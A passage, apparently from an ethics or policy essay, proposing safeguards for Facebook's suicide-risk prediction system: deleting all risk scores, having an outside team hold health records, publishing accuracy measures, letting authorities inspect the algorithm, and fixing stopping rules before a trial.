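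The deadline for deleting scores should also cover high scores. Facebook's 30-day limit excluded them, though keeping these scores could harm people most. The outside team, not the company, should hold any health records needed to learn who later attempted suicide, and should delete them when the analysis ends.

The platform should publish the system's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, whatever they are, and say which event and period they refer to. It need not publish the algorithm. Halsband and Heinrichs suggest giving the competent authorities access to it, as drug companies do when they test new medicines. This would also address Facebook's worry that people would game a system they understood. Before the trial starts, the researchers should announce what rate of harm would end it early and what result would make the company abandon the system.
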